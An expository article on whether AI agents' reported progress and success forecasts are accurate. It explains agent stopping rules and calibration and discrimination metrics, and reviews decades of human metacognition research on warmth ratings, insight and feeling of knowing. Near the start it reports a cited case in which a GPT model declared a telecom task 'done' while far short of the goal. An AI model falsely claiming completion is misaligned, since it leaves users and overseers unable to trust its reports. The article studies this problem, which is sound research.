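# Do AI agents know how far along they are? Self-reported progress on long tasks, tested against research on human metacognition

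## What a sense of progress is and how its accuracy is measured

A sense of progress is a judgment about how close a task is to its solution. People form such judgments when they work on crosswords, proofs and car repairs. Psychologists have tested these judgments and related ones, such as the feeling that one knows an answer, since the 1960s. Developers now ask agents for the same kind of judgment. Agents are language models that work in a loop, using tools and reading the results, until the model or the surrounding software ends the loop. For an agent, "sense of progress" refers only to what the agent reports and implies nothing about experience.

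An agent's reported progress can differ from its actual progress. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run in which a GPT model had to raise the speed of a simulated connection to at least 200 Mbps. The task came from τ²-bench, a public set of customer-service tasks, and was run in a mode without a simulated customer, where the model can end the run by calling a tool named "done". The model called it when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, so the run ended with the goal unmet.

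Many agents run in a loop. The runtime, which is the program around the model, supplies the task and the history so far. The model picks an action, such as a database query, and the runtime carries it out and returns the result. To end the loop, a developer can write a rule that checks the state of the task directly, but each kind of task needs its own rule. The model can instead signal when to stop, and that signal is available for every kind of task.

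Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that in 13 of them, the normal decision to continue or stop depends on something the model generates. CAMEL stops when the model writes a fixed phrase. OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK stop when a reply contains no tool call, and Hugging Face's smolagents gives the model a dedicated tool for submitting its final answer. Three frameworks leave the decision to their own code, and the survey could not classify the remaining one from its documentation. Some frameworks also cap the number of turns, which limits a runaway agent but doesn't show that the task is complete. The survey chose frameworks for coverage rather than at random, so 13 of 17 is not an estimate of the proportion across all agent software.

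The software that runs an agent can wrongly label a run as finished even when the model hasn't claimed to be done. In OpenHands, a runtime for coding agents, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to "finished", although the same code has a separate status for runs that are stuck. A run can therefore be recorded as finished when the agent has only paused to comment halfway through.

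### Five questions behind one word

"Progress" covers at least five questions, and their correct answers can be very different. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that act in simulated homes, uses the example task "put the key on the table." Suppose the agent has just picked up the key.

- How much is done now? None of what the task requires, since the key is not on the table.
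- Did the last step help? Yes. Holding the key is a precondition for placing it, so the benchmark counts the pickup as progress, and would count dropping the key as regression.
- Will the task succeed? Probably, but that depends on steps the agent has not taken and on how many it has left.
- Is the task finished? No.
- How long will it take? Perhaps a step or two.

Each question also has its own ground truth. An evaluator can check current progress against the current state of the world, and the effect of a step against the states before and after it. A forecast of success can be checked only once the run ends, and an estimate of time has to be checked against a clock. Progress can also go backwards. For example, a television that the agent has switched on may go off again. Yang and colleagues keep checking such conditions for as long as they matter.

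A percentage alone doesn't show whether it measures the work completed or the chance of success. A run that has met nine of ten requirements and cannot meet the tenth is 90% done but has no chance of success. A percentage can also express the agent's confidence in its own judgment, so an agent can be 95% sure that nothing is done yet. To measure this confidence, Yang and colleagues ask for the probability that the agent's list of satisfied requirements is exactly right, with no omissions or additions.

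Success forecasts depend on what the forecaster has seen. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) define the quantity being forecast as the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a task, given the information available at the time. Before the work starts, that information is the task description and the existing code. Midway, it includes part of the trajectory, which is the record of the agent's messages, actions and results. Afterwards, it includes the proposed solution. In their experiments a second agent built on the same model makes the forecast, so "self-assessment" here means that a model judges work done by the same model, but not always that a running agent judges its own work.

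### Monitoring and control

A framework from psychology fits the telecom run well. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides thinking into two levels. The object level does the work, such as searching memory for a name, and the meta level holds a model of that work. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level. Control runs in the other direction and can start, continue or end an action. Control brings in no information itself, so it needs monitoring, and a system may act on its monitoring even when the monitoring is poor.

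Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it on the coming test. They later recalled 49% of the items. Each student had only one study trial per item, and more might have helped. The decision to stop followed reasonably from the judgment "I know this now", but that judgment was wrong about half the time. The telecom run looks similar from the outside, though it doesn't show why the model called "done".

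That gap in the evidence comes from the design of the loop. A researcher can record a student's confidence separately from the student's decision to stop studying. But when a runtime stops on a model's signal, the same output is both the report and the decision. A false "done" may come from a wrong estimate of progress or from a habit of stopping after a certain kind of result. To study monitoring alone, researchers have to collect a report that doesn't affect what the agent does. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses a separate probe to elicit the probability that completion is warranted, and the answer has no effect on the agent's tools or stopping rule.

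Nelson and Narens also treated introspection as a specialist in optics treats a telescope, as an instrument that produces valid output but has distortions to chart. The same approach can be applied to agents' self-reports without making any claim about inner life. This is useful because the vocabulary is loose. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) include judgments of progress under monitoring but find no agreed definition of metacognition for language models.

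People judge their own thinking at different points in a task, and each judgment can inform a different decision. *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) places several of these judgments on a timeline of reasoning and problem solving. The table adds two judgments from other research, feeling of knowing and warmth, and pairs each stage with the closest agent report.

| Moment | Judgment in people | Decision it can feed | Closest report from an agent |
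|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Initial judgment of solvability; feeling of knowing | Start, give up or ask for help | Success forecast from the task description |
| A first answer comes to mind | Feeling of rightness | Accept it or think again | Forecast after a first draft |
| During the work | Warmth rating; intermediate confidence | Continue, switch strategy or give the current answer | Progress report; revised forecast |
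| An answer is ready | Final confidence | Submit it or answer "don't know" | Completion claim; review of the result |
| After giving up | Final judgment of solvability | Seek help or drop the problem | Report that the task is blocked |

A feeling of knowing is a judgment, made before an answer is found, that one will be able to find it. In Nelson and Narens's account, a quick first feeling of knowing starts the search through memory, and a renewed one after each failed attempt helps determine whether the search continues. A warmth rating, which people repeat while they work, records how close they feel to the solution, from cold to hot. Both judgments concern an answer not yet found, whereas final confidence concerns an answer that already exists. An agent's success forecast and its completion claim differ in the same way, and skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at the other. Nelson and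 Narens cite work by Leonesio and Nelson in which even three forward-looking judgments about memory were not highly correlated with one another.

### Measures of accuracy

The usual measures all use N reports, each with a stated probability p between 0 and 1 and an outcome y that is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the example of a person or model that reports 75% confidence over many trials and is well calibrated if 75% of the answers are correct. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, and a negative value means underconfidence. Steyvers and Peters point out that a forecaster who is penalized heavily for confident errors may do best to be underconfident.

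An average can look good while large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents some of that cancelling by sorting the reports into bins of similar confidence, often ten of equal width:

ECE = Σ w × |a − c|

For each bin, w is the share of all reports that fall into it, a is the success rate there, and c is the mean forecast there. The Brier score uses no bins. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

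Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A perfect score on both measures is zero. Neither measures discrimination separately, which is the ability to give higher ratings to cases that succeed than to cases that fail. Psychologists also call discrimination resolution or metacognitive sensitivity.

Measuring discrimination means comparing every success with every failure. *New improved gamma* illustrates the setting with a participant who rates 50 word pairs for the chance of later recall and then recalls 30. Setting each of the 30 recalled items against each of the 20 forgotten ones gives 600 comparisons. Let C be the number in which the success had the higher rating (concordant pairs), D the number in which the failure had it (discordant pairs), and T the number of ties. Then:

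AUROC = (C + T/2) / (C + D + T)

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. It runs from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Gamma runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Nelson and Narens chose gamma for memory research because it makes no assumption about how ratings are distributed and because it excludes ties, which are unavoidable in such experiments.

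The two are the same measure on different scales when there are no ties. With T at zero, AUROC is C / (C + D), and the share of discordant pairs is 1 − AUROC. Gamma is the first share minus the second:

gamma = AUROC − (1 − AUROC) = 2 × AUROC − 1

Without ties, a gamma of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75. But if half of all comparisons are tied and the success is rated higher in all the rest, gamma is 1.0 while AUROC is still 0.75.

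### Ten runs, two agents

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and succeed on four. Agent A forecasts 80% every time. Agent B forecasts 90% on the four runs that succeed and 70% on the six that fail. The last column shows a forecaster that always gives the true success rate, 40%.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Constant 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0 |
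| Brier score | 0.40 | 0.298 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gamma | undefined | 1.0 | undefined |

All of A's forecasts fall in one bin, where the mean forecast is 0.80 and the success rate is 0.40, so the ECE is 0.40. The Brier score is (4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.40. All 24 comparisons between a success and a failure are ties, so AUROC is 0.5 and gamma is undefined, because its denominator counts only untied pairs.

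B's forecasts fall into two bins. The successes contribute 0.4 × |1 − 0.9| = 0.04 and the failures 0.6 × |0 − 0.7| = 0.42, for an ECE of 0.46. The Brier score is (4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.298. B has the worse ECE even though it gave every success a higher forecast than any failure.

B is the more useful agent if someone knows how to interpret its forecasts. A user who inspects every run with a forecast below 80% will catch all six of B's failures and spend no time on its successes. No cutoff does this for A. But software that accepts any run with a forecast above 50% will accept all ten runs from either agent, including B's six failures. Good discrimination is useful only after someone has used past outcomes to set the threshold. The same outcomes could also correct B's calibration, because they show that its runs with a 70% forecast fail. Correcting A in this way can only turn it into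 the constant 40% forecaster, which has an ECE of zero but does not distinguish successes from failures.

B's pattern has been observed in experiments. Nelson and Narens cite one in which people's confidence had a gamma of 1.0 but was too high throughout. They side with earlier researchers who considered resolution more fundamental than calibration. Steyvers and Peters show a milder version in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions but was clearly overconfident.

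Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins, which can change how A and B rank even when their forecasts and results stay the same. With two bins, split at 50%, all of B's forecasts fall in the same bin. Their mean is 0.78 and the success rate is 0.40, so B's ECE falls to 0.38, which is now better than A's.

The Brier score avoids this problem because it needs no bins, but it combines calibration and discrimination in one number. If runs are grouped so that every forecast in a group is the same, the score equals the average squared calibration gap, minus the variance of the groups' success rates, plus a constant that depends only on the overall success rate (here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24). Both averages are weighted by group size. The score is 0.16 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.40 for A and 0.298 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.298 for B. Lower is better, so B scores better than A despite its worse calibration,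 because its discrimination term is larger. Forecasting 40% for every run scores better than both, at 0.24, but gives no information about any single run. Reports should therefore include the success rate with a Brier score and a measure of calibration with AUROC.

### Why human and agent figures are only roughly comparable

Converting gamma into AUROC puts human and agent results on one scale, but a small difference between the converted figures means little. Many human studies use rating scales with only a few steps, which produce many ties, and ties inflate gamma relative to AUROC. The outcome y can also differ between studies. Kaddour and colleagues define it as the success of the task, while Yang and colleagues define it as the correctness of the agent's judgment, so under the second definition an agent that confidently and correctly expects failure counts as right.

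Task difficulty also affects these measures. According to *The future of metacognition research*, AUROC does not depend on a general preference for high or low ratings, but it does vary with performance on the task. The same review says gamma depends on both. This contradicts part of Nelson and Narens's case for gamma, which was that its expected value stays constant when a person's confidence threshold moves. Newer measures are designed to remove the influence of performance. Liu and colleagues describe one that divides meta-d′, a person's sensitivity to their own errors, by d′, their sensitivity on the underlying task. This ratio works for simple choices, such as whether a stimulus was present, but a coding job that takes hours and ends in a patch has no obvious d′.

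Psychologists and agent researchers also select cases differently. Classic feeling-of-knowing experiments keep only the questions that a person failed to answer, then offer, for example, four alternatives, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Agent studies usually score every task. Psychologists also tend to compute gamma for each person and then average the results, whereas agent studies often pool all reports. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a pooled AUROC can be high merely because some tasks are easier than others.

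## Warmth ratings: how close people feel to a solution

A warmth rating assumes that solvers can tell how close they are to a solution. Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, who wrote some of the earliest problem-solving programs, thought that people often can. In their account, a person compares the current state of a problem with the goal and makes a move if it brings the two closer, or "warmer". Their program Logic Theorist searched for proofs this way, and they expected the method to carry over to algebra and geometry. If people work like this, their warmth ratings should rise steadily as they near the answer.

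Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested this prediction on two kinds of problem. People solve incremental problems, such as school algebra, step by step. On insight problems, they tend to get stuck until they see the problem differently, and then the answer comes suddenly. Psychologists disagreed about whether such sudden solutions exist, and Weisberg and Alba had written in 1981 that there was no evidence for them. Metcalfe and Wiebe accepted that this was true at the time.

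One of the insight problems concerns water lilies that double in area every 24 hours. A lake has one lily at the start of summer and is completely covered after 60 days. On which day is it half covered? The answer is day 59, because the covered area doubles on the last day, though it is tempting to say day 30.

One of their algebra problems asks for a and b:

3a + 6b = 5

2a − b = 1

The second equation gives b = 2a − 1. Substituting this into the first gives 15a − 6 = 5, so a = 11/15 and b = 7/15. Each step leaves less to do, and someone who knows the method can see how many steps remain.

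The warmth records below are invented for illustration. They use a scale from 1 (cold) to 7 (hot), with a rating every 15 seconds.

| | Start | 15 s | 30 s | 45 s | 60 s | With the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, correct | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Lilies, correct (day 59) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Lilies, wrong (day 30) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The first two rows show the contrast Metcalfe and Wiebe expected. The third shows a pattern Metcalfe had found a year earlier, in which warmth ratings rise before a wrong answer.

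### The two experiments of 1987

Each solver had a sheet of 3-cm lines, one below the other, with "cold" at the left end and "hot" at the right. The experimenter clicked every 15 seconds, and at each click the solver put a slash through the next line to show how close the solution felt. Metcalfe had previously asked people to write numbers, but a slash takes less attention away from the problem.

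Metcalfe and Wiebe measured the rise in warmth in two ways. Both compare the first slash with the last one before the answer, excluding the slash made with the answer. Differential warmth is the distance between the two slashes along the scale. Angular warmth is the angle of the line that joins them on the sheet, so it also depends on time. Suppose two records move from the far left to the middle, one in a minute and the other in two. Their differential warmth is the same, but the faster record has the greater angular warmth. Metcalfe and Wiebe could not decide which measure was more appropriate and reported both.

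They then ranked each person's correctly solved problems by the size of the rise in warmth and computed gamma between that ranking and problem type. A positive gamma here means that warmth rose more on incremental problems than on insight problems.

In the first experiment, 26 paid volunteers each received five insight problems and five incremental puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Seven gave no usable records because they solved none of the problems of one type or solved them immediately. For the other 19, the average gamma was .26 for angular warmth and .23 for differential warmth. The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The first figure passes the usual 5% threshold only on a one-tailed test, which looks only for a difference in the expected direction. Metcalfe and Wiebe call the second figure significant on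 a one-tailed test, but their t value of 1.63 is below the 1.73 required with 19 people.

The second experiment gave a clearer result. Seventy-three psychology students worked on problems from a high-school algebra textbook and on insight problems that needed little work beyond the key idea, with four minutes for each problem. Thirty-nine gave usable warmth records, and the average gammas were .35 (angular) and .32 (differential), both significant on a two-tailed test. In the last minute before a correct answer, warmth rose gradually on algebra problems and hardly at all on insight problems.

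A gamma of .35 is a moderate difference. If there are no ties, it means the algebra problem showed the larger rise in about two out of three comparisons. Warmth records therefore differ on average between the two kinds of problem, but one record is weak evidence of which kind a person was working on.

The exclusions also limit what the result covers. The researchers removed any problem that a student could answer at once, and the warmth analysis included only students who had at least one correct answer of each type with three or more ratings, which excluded nearly half of them. The remaining data describe people who found the problems hard and then solved them, so the data cannot show whether warmth distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones.

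### Forecasts made before the work

Before working on each set of five problems, the students in the second experiment also arranged the problem cards from the one they thought they were most likely to solve to the least likely. They then estimated their probability of solving each one. The analysis required at least one success and one failure on each type of problem, and 48 students met that requirement.

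| | Insight | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma between a student's own ranking and results | .08 | .40 |
| Gamma between the group's success rates and the student's results | .77 | .60 |
| Average forecast of success | 59% | 73% |
| Actual success rate | 34% | 55% |

The students' rankings predicted fairly well which algebra problems they would solve, but did no better than chance on insight problems. A ranking has no ties, so these gammas convert directly into an AUROC of 0.70 for algebra and 0.54 for insight. Five problems give at most six pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, so a single student's gamma means little, and only the average over many students is informative.

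The students were overconfident by 25 percentage points on insight problems and 18 on algebra. Metcalfe and Wiebe describe the evidence for this difference as fairly weak. The difference is significant only on a one-tailed test, and a change of scale could remove it because the students also did worse on insight problems.

The near-zero gamma in the first row of the table is evidence about self-knowledge only if the insight problems differed in difficulty, because nobody could have ranked equally hard problems. To check this, the researchers ranked the problems by the share of students who solved them and compared that ranking with each student's results. The gamma, shown in the second row, was .77, so the problems did differ in difficulty, and in much the same way for everyone. Each student's own results made up about 2% of the group ranking, which inflates the figure slightly.

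Even on algebra, other people's results were thus a better predictor of which problems a student would solve than the student's own predictions. Metcalfe and Wiebe called the idea that people have special access to information about their own performance "overwhelmingly wrong in this experiment".

People know things about themselves that others don't, such as what they have studied and how a problem struck them at first glance. But a forecast of one's own success adds information only if it improves on what other people's results already predict. The 1987 comparison was somewhat uneven, because the group ranking drew on 48 sets of results while each student had only read the cards. It shows that a record of past attempts, when one existed, was a better guide than the students' own forecasts, though students who had seen that record might have ranked the problems well.

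The group ranking gives every student the same forecast, so it cannot predict which of two students will solve a given problem. A direct test of private knowledge would check, for each problem, whether the students who ranked it higher solved it more often. The published gammas compare problems within a student, so they don't show whether this happens.

Developers can get the same baseline for agents by running other agents on the same task and recording how often they succeed. Comparing several runs of the same task also keeps differences in difficulty between tasks from inflating a pooled AUROC.

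### When warmth rises before a wrong answer

*Premonitions of insight predict impending error* (Metcalfe, 1986) included the wrong answers that the 1987 warmth analysis left out. Every 10 seconds, people working on insight problems and anagrams rated how close they felt to the solution. Metcalfe and Wiebe report that on 78% of correctly solved items, the rating rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale over the whole period before the solution. Ratings rose more gradually before wrong answers.

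On these problems, anyone who used growing warmth to decide which answers to trust would have tended to choose the wrong ones.

Metcalfe and Wiebe suggested that the gradual rise might come from a special decision-making strategy and have little to do with progress on the problem. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, explain how this could happen. A solver has a candidate answer that doesn't quite fit. The experiment accepts only answers that the solver is sure of, so the solver gradually decides that the candidate is good enough, and the rating rises as they become more willing to accept it. With a correct insight, the solver doesn't need this persuasion because the answer fits as soon as it appears.

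In the invented record for "day 30", the solver could have thought of the answer after 15 seconds. The later ratings would then reflect fading doubt about that answer, even though they look just like the ratings of someone working through the algebra.

Hedne and colleagues, including Metcalfe, say that settling for an answer might also explain the main 1987 result, the gradual rise in warmth on incremental problems. The 1987 data cannot rule this out, because the students never reported when they first thought of the answer they gave. An experiment could test this by asking people to state every candidate answer as soon as it occurs to them. If warmth rises before the first candidate appears, that rise reflects something other than settling.

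### Later tests within one kind of problem

The 1987 experiments compared different sets of problems, which could differ in more than how people solve them. The algebra problems were easier for these students and used methods learned at school. To avoid this, later researchers used one kind of problem and asked people after each solution whether it had come with an "Aha!" experience.

Hedne and colleagues showed 51 students 32 magic tricks, each in a 15-second video that played up to three times. The students rated their warmth between showings and pressed a key when they thought they knew how the magician had done the trick. They could give answers they were unsure of, and then rated their confidence in each one. After exclusions, 971 solutions remained, 29% of them with an Aha! experience. Only 212 had enough ratings for the warmth analysis.

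That analysis found no significant difference. On a 100-point scale, warmth rose by an average of 2.9 points before Aha! solutions and 0.3 points before the others, and individual records varied widely in both groups. These figures leave out the last rating before the key press because some students waited briefly before reporting a solution they had found. With that rating included, the averages were about 13 and 12 points.

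Warmth was almost flat before both kinds of solution, so the lack of a difference between them does not mean that Aha! solutions built up gradually. The solutions without an Aha! also lacked the steady climb seen in algebra. The settling explanation would predict this, since these students did not need to convince themselves of an answer before giving it. However, magic tricks may also offer fewer visible steps than algebra, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

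*Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues, 2018) did find a difference between solutions with and without an Aha! experience. Each riddle gave three words, such as "power", "shoe" and "radish", and asked for a fourth that forms a compound with all of them, here "horse". Thirty-six adults had 30 seconds for each of 90 German riddles and rated their warmth from 0 to 4 about every five seconds. Across the last three ratings before a correct answer, warmth rose by 2.59 points when the person reported an Aha! and by 1.43 when they did not. The comparison rests on only about four solutions without an Aha! per person.

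Kizilirmak and colleagues see their result as agreeing with the 1987 study, because warmth rose suddenly before an insight in both. But in the ratings made before the answer, Metcalfe and Wiebe found that warmth rose less on insight problems, whereas on the riddles it rose more for Aha! solutions. By the 1987 study's differential measure, riddles solved with an Aha! after exactly three ratings would count as the more incremental ones.

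The timing of the ratings may explain this. A surge in the last ten seconds can fall entirely between two ratings 15 seconds apart, but not between ratings five seconds apart. The 1987 method could therefore have recorded a flat line where more frequent ratings would have shown a steep climb. Kizilirmak and colleagues raise another possibility, that some people already had the answer at the last rating or two and were checking it against the three words. In that case, the surge comes after the solution and doesn't predict it.

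Asking for ratings more often has its own drawback, because each rating interrupts the work. Kizilirmak and colleagues noticed that people who gave warmth ratings reported Aha! experiences at a different rate than people in the team's earlier riddle experiments, which had no warmth ratings. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the interruptions may not be the cause.

### Can a warmth record identify an insight?

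Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining an insight problem, for a given person, as one where that person's warmth ratings stay low and then jump at the solution. This would settle which problems qualify, but it would also make it true by definition that warmth is flat before an insight. Checking the proposal therefore requires some independent sign of insight.

Laukkonen and Tangen (2018), in *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, used people's own reports to detect insight. Eighty students had a minute to solve each of 20 verbal insight problems. They rated their warmth every 10 seconds and said after each answer whether they had experienced an insight. The researchers classed a solution as a "warmth insight" if the ratings showed no progress before it. This test needed two ratings, but only 180 of the 631 correct answers had them because the rest came too quickly.

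Students who reported many insights also tended to have many flat warmth records, with a correlation of .61 across people. Across individual problems, the correlation was only .08 and not significant. Students reported an insight for 75.6% of flat records, but also for 50.8% of rising ones.

These percentages suggest a somewhat closer link than the correlation does. If flat and rising records were equally common, the percentages would imply a correlation of about .26. The paper gives no counts for the four combinations, so the two results are hard to reconcile, but both are too weak to classify individual solutions.

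Laukkonen and Tangen suggest why warmth ratings can rise even when the solution comes as an insight. A person may feel steady progress with one approach, suddenly realize that it is wrong, and then see the answer. The person did feel the earlier warmth, but it was unrelated to the eventual solution. They conclude that warmth ratings can measure perceived progress, but that self-reports are better for detecting insight.

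### What a cold rating means

The flat records may reflect accurate monitoring, since someone who is still trying to halve 60 days has made no progress on the lily problem. Kizilirmak and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Danek, Williams and Wiley that tracked understanding more directly, by having people repeatedly rate how relevant certain verbs were to the method behind a magic trick as they tried to work it out. Their ratings shifted towards the right verbs gradually when they solved a trick without an Aha!, and more suddenly when they solved it with one. In the sudden cases, understanding seems to have changed late, so there was little earlier progress for warmth ratings to reflect.

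A cold rating can therefore accurately reflect how much is done now but poorly predict how long the solution will take, since a solver can feel cold seconds before finding it. Warmth also starts low when people fail. On riddles that people never solved, average warmth stayed between 0 and 1 for the full 30 seconds, with only a slight upward drift. Low warmth early on is thus a poor reason to give up on a problem that may need a new point of view. It is also no reason to doubt the eventual answer. In most studies, sudden solutions are correct more often than others, although Strickland, Wiley and Ohlsson (2022), in *Hints and the Aha-Accuracy Effect in Insight Problem Solving*, found no significant difference on matchstick puzzles when they gave no hint.

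*Aha! moments correspond to metacognitive prediction errors* (2026) proposes that people predict how long a problem will take and have an Aha! experience when they solve it much sooner. Two large preregistered experiments supported this link. If the theory is right, people learn that their forecast was too pessimistic only when they reach the answer, which is too late for the forecast to guide their work.

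Researchers still rely on the 1987 result. Danek, in *Metacognitive aspects of insight problem solving*, cites it for the claim that people typically cannot monitor their progress on insight problems, but leaves open whether some monitoring is possible. The three later warmth studies did not repeat the original comparison, since none of them included algebra or other incremental problems.

The best-supported finding is that people often feel far from a solution shortly before an insight. The 1986 and 1987 studies both support it, and the riddle study narrows "shortly before" to about the last ten seconds. The steady rise in ratings on algebra problems is weaker evidence of accurate monitoring, because it comes mainly from 39 students and settling for an answer could produce the same curve. The rise before wrong answers is ambiguous in the same way, but it matters in practice whatever its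 cause, because a person can report getting steadily closer and then give a wrong answer.

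## Feeling of knowing in people and in language models

The students in the 1987 experiment forecast their results before they started work, and their forecasts were much more accurate for algebra than for insight problems. Psychologists first studied such forecasts in research on memory, to learn whether people who cannot recall an answer can still tell that they know it.

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested the feeling of knowing in three steps. A participant first tries to recall the answer to a question. If that fails, the participant judges whether they would recognize the answer, and then tries to pick it out from several alternatives. This last step provides the ground truth for checking the judgment, because it can reveal knowledge that the participant failed to recall. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) give the example of a question about the solar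 system with the alternatives Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

In two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, Hart found that people who could not recall an answer predicted fairly accurately whether they would recognize it. According to Koriat (1995), many later studies replicated this result, some by testing later recall or relearning instead of recognition. The predictions are typically better than chance but far from perfect.

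Hart thought this ability was useful because memory is unreliable. Someone who knows that an answer is missing from memory can stop searching and look it up. People do seem to use the feeling this way. Nelson and colleagues found that people searched longer before giving up when the feeling was stronger, but only when they had no answer to offer. When they had guessed wrongly, the relation disappeared or reversed.

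In a second 1986 study, summarized by Metcalfe and Wiebe, Metcalfe applied the method to problem solving. Participants ranked trivia questions they could not answer by how likely they were to remember the answer on a later test, and ranked insight problems by how likely they were to solve them. The trivia rankings predicted later memory well, but the correlation between the insight rankings and success on those problems was not reliably different from zero.

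Metcalfe took this as evidence that people cannot foresee an insight. The comparison also set problem solving against memory, but the algebra rankings of 1987 count against the possible explanation that people cannot forecast their success on problems of any kind. Still, a trivia answer is either in memory or not when the person makes the forecast, while the solution to a problem has yet to be worked out. Most long agent tasks are like the problems in this respect.

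### Three explanations of the feeling

Hart explained the feeling of knowing as direct access, in which some part of memory detects whether the answer is there even when the person cannot retrieve it. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) compares this to a computer's directory, which shows whether a file exists without anyone having to open it.

The other two explanations treat the feeling as an inference from indirect evidence, or cues. In one, the cue is how familiar the question is. In the other, it is how much information comes to mind during the search for an answer, which Koriat calls accessibility.

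On ordinary questions, all three explanations predict Hart's result, because people who know an answer have usually seen the terms of the question before and can often recall something related. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need cases where the question is familiar but the answer is unknown, or where much of what comes to mind is wrong.

### Familiar problems with unknown answers

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, created such cases with arithmetic. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, describe the procedure:

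1. A problem with two two-digit numbers, such as 23 × 27, appears on a screen.
2. The participant has 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. The researchers set this limit so that nobody could retrieve the answer before choosing.
3. After choosing to retrieve, the participant has 1.4 seconds to start answering. After choosing to calculate, they have 20 seconds.
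4. A correct retrieval within the time limit earns far more than a correct calculation.
5. Some problems come up repeatedly, so participants gradually learn their answers.

The choice to retrieve serves as a quick feeling of knowing. These choices were mostly right, but exposure to the parts of a problem predicted them better than knowledge of the answer did. Reder and Ritter found this by separately varying how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw the parts. They also tested familiar pairs of numbers with a different operator. Participants chose to retrieve as often as on the original problems, although they had never learned the new answers.

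Quick access to a wrong answer explains this more easily than direct access to the right one, since a participant may have mistaken the altered problem for the original and begun to recall the original's answer. To test this possibility, Schunn and colleagues included problems that participants saw often but seldom answered. On five out of seven presentations of these problems, the screen went blank right after the choice. Half of all problems used multiplication, and half used an invented operation called "sharp". For example, 52 sharp 34 is (5 + 3) × (2 + 4) × 3 = 144, and participants gave only the last two digits, 44.

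The 20 participants in the analysis usually chose well. The gamma between their choices and their ability to give a correct answer within 1.4 seconds was .82 for multiplication and .87 for sharp. On the seldom-answered problems, the more often they had seen a problem, the more likely they were to choose retrieval. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional presentation raised the odds of choosing retrieval by about 14%, with the number of attempted answers and the study time held constant. More attempted answers did not raise the odds. People therefore seem to have been responding to the familiarity of the problem.

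Schunn and colleagues also report that seldom-answered and ordinary problems led to retrieval equally often once participants had spent the same total time on them. That comparison is less informative, because an explanation based on learned answers could also predict equal rates. A presentation without an answer took well under a second and a correct calculation took more than seven seconds, so participants had done roughly the same amount of calculation on any two problems with equal total times.

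*Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (Schwartz and Metcalfe, 1992) reports similar evidence from experiments with pairs of words. Rating the first word for pleasantness beforehand made people feel more likely to know the second, but did not help them recall it. Producing the second word themselves, instead of just reading it, improved recall but did not change the feeling. In a third experiment, with general-knowledge questions, seeing either the question's terms or the answer beforehand strengthened the feeling, so familiarity with the question is not the only influence on it.

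Brain recordings suggest that the judgment begins early. In *Knowing we know before we know*, Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009) repeated the arithmetic task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. Activity on trials with a correct retrieval differed from activity on calculation trials 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared. The comparison includes 19 of the original 35 people, partly because nine never retrieved a correct answer in time.

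### Information that comes to mind, right or wrong

Koriat objected to how Hart's method handles wrong answers. Suppose someone names Liechtenstein as the small country between France and Spain. The experimenter knows that the answer is Andorra and asks how likely the person is to recognize the right answer. The question may reveal that Liechtenstein was wrong. The method also assumes that the feeling of knowing is about Andorra, when the person may be thinking only about Liechtenstein.

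Koriat therefore asked for a rating on every trial. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, they named the colors of words for about 18 seconds, which kept them from rehearsing the letters. They then reported as many letters as they wished, earning a point for each correct letter but nothing if any letter was wrong. Finally, they rated, from 0 to 100, their chance of recognizing the string, and tried to pick it out of eight strings.

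The ratings predicted recognition with an average gamma of .55. They also rose with the number of letters reported, whether or not the letters were correct:

| Letters reported | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean feeling-of-knowing rating | 17.9 | 20.8 | 40.1 | 63.7 | 87.6 |
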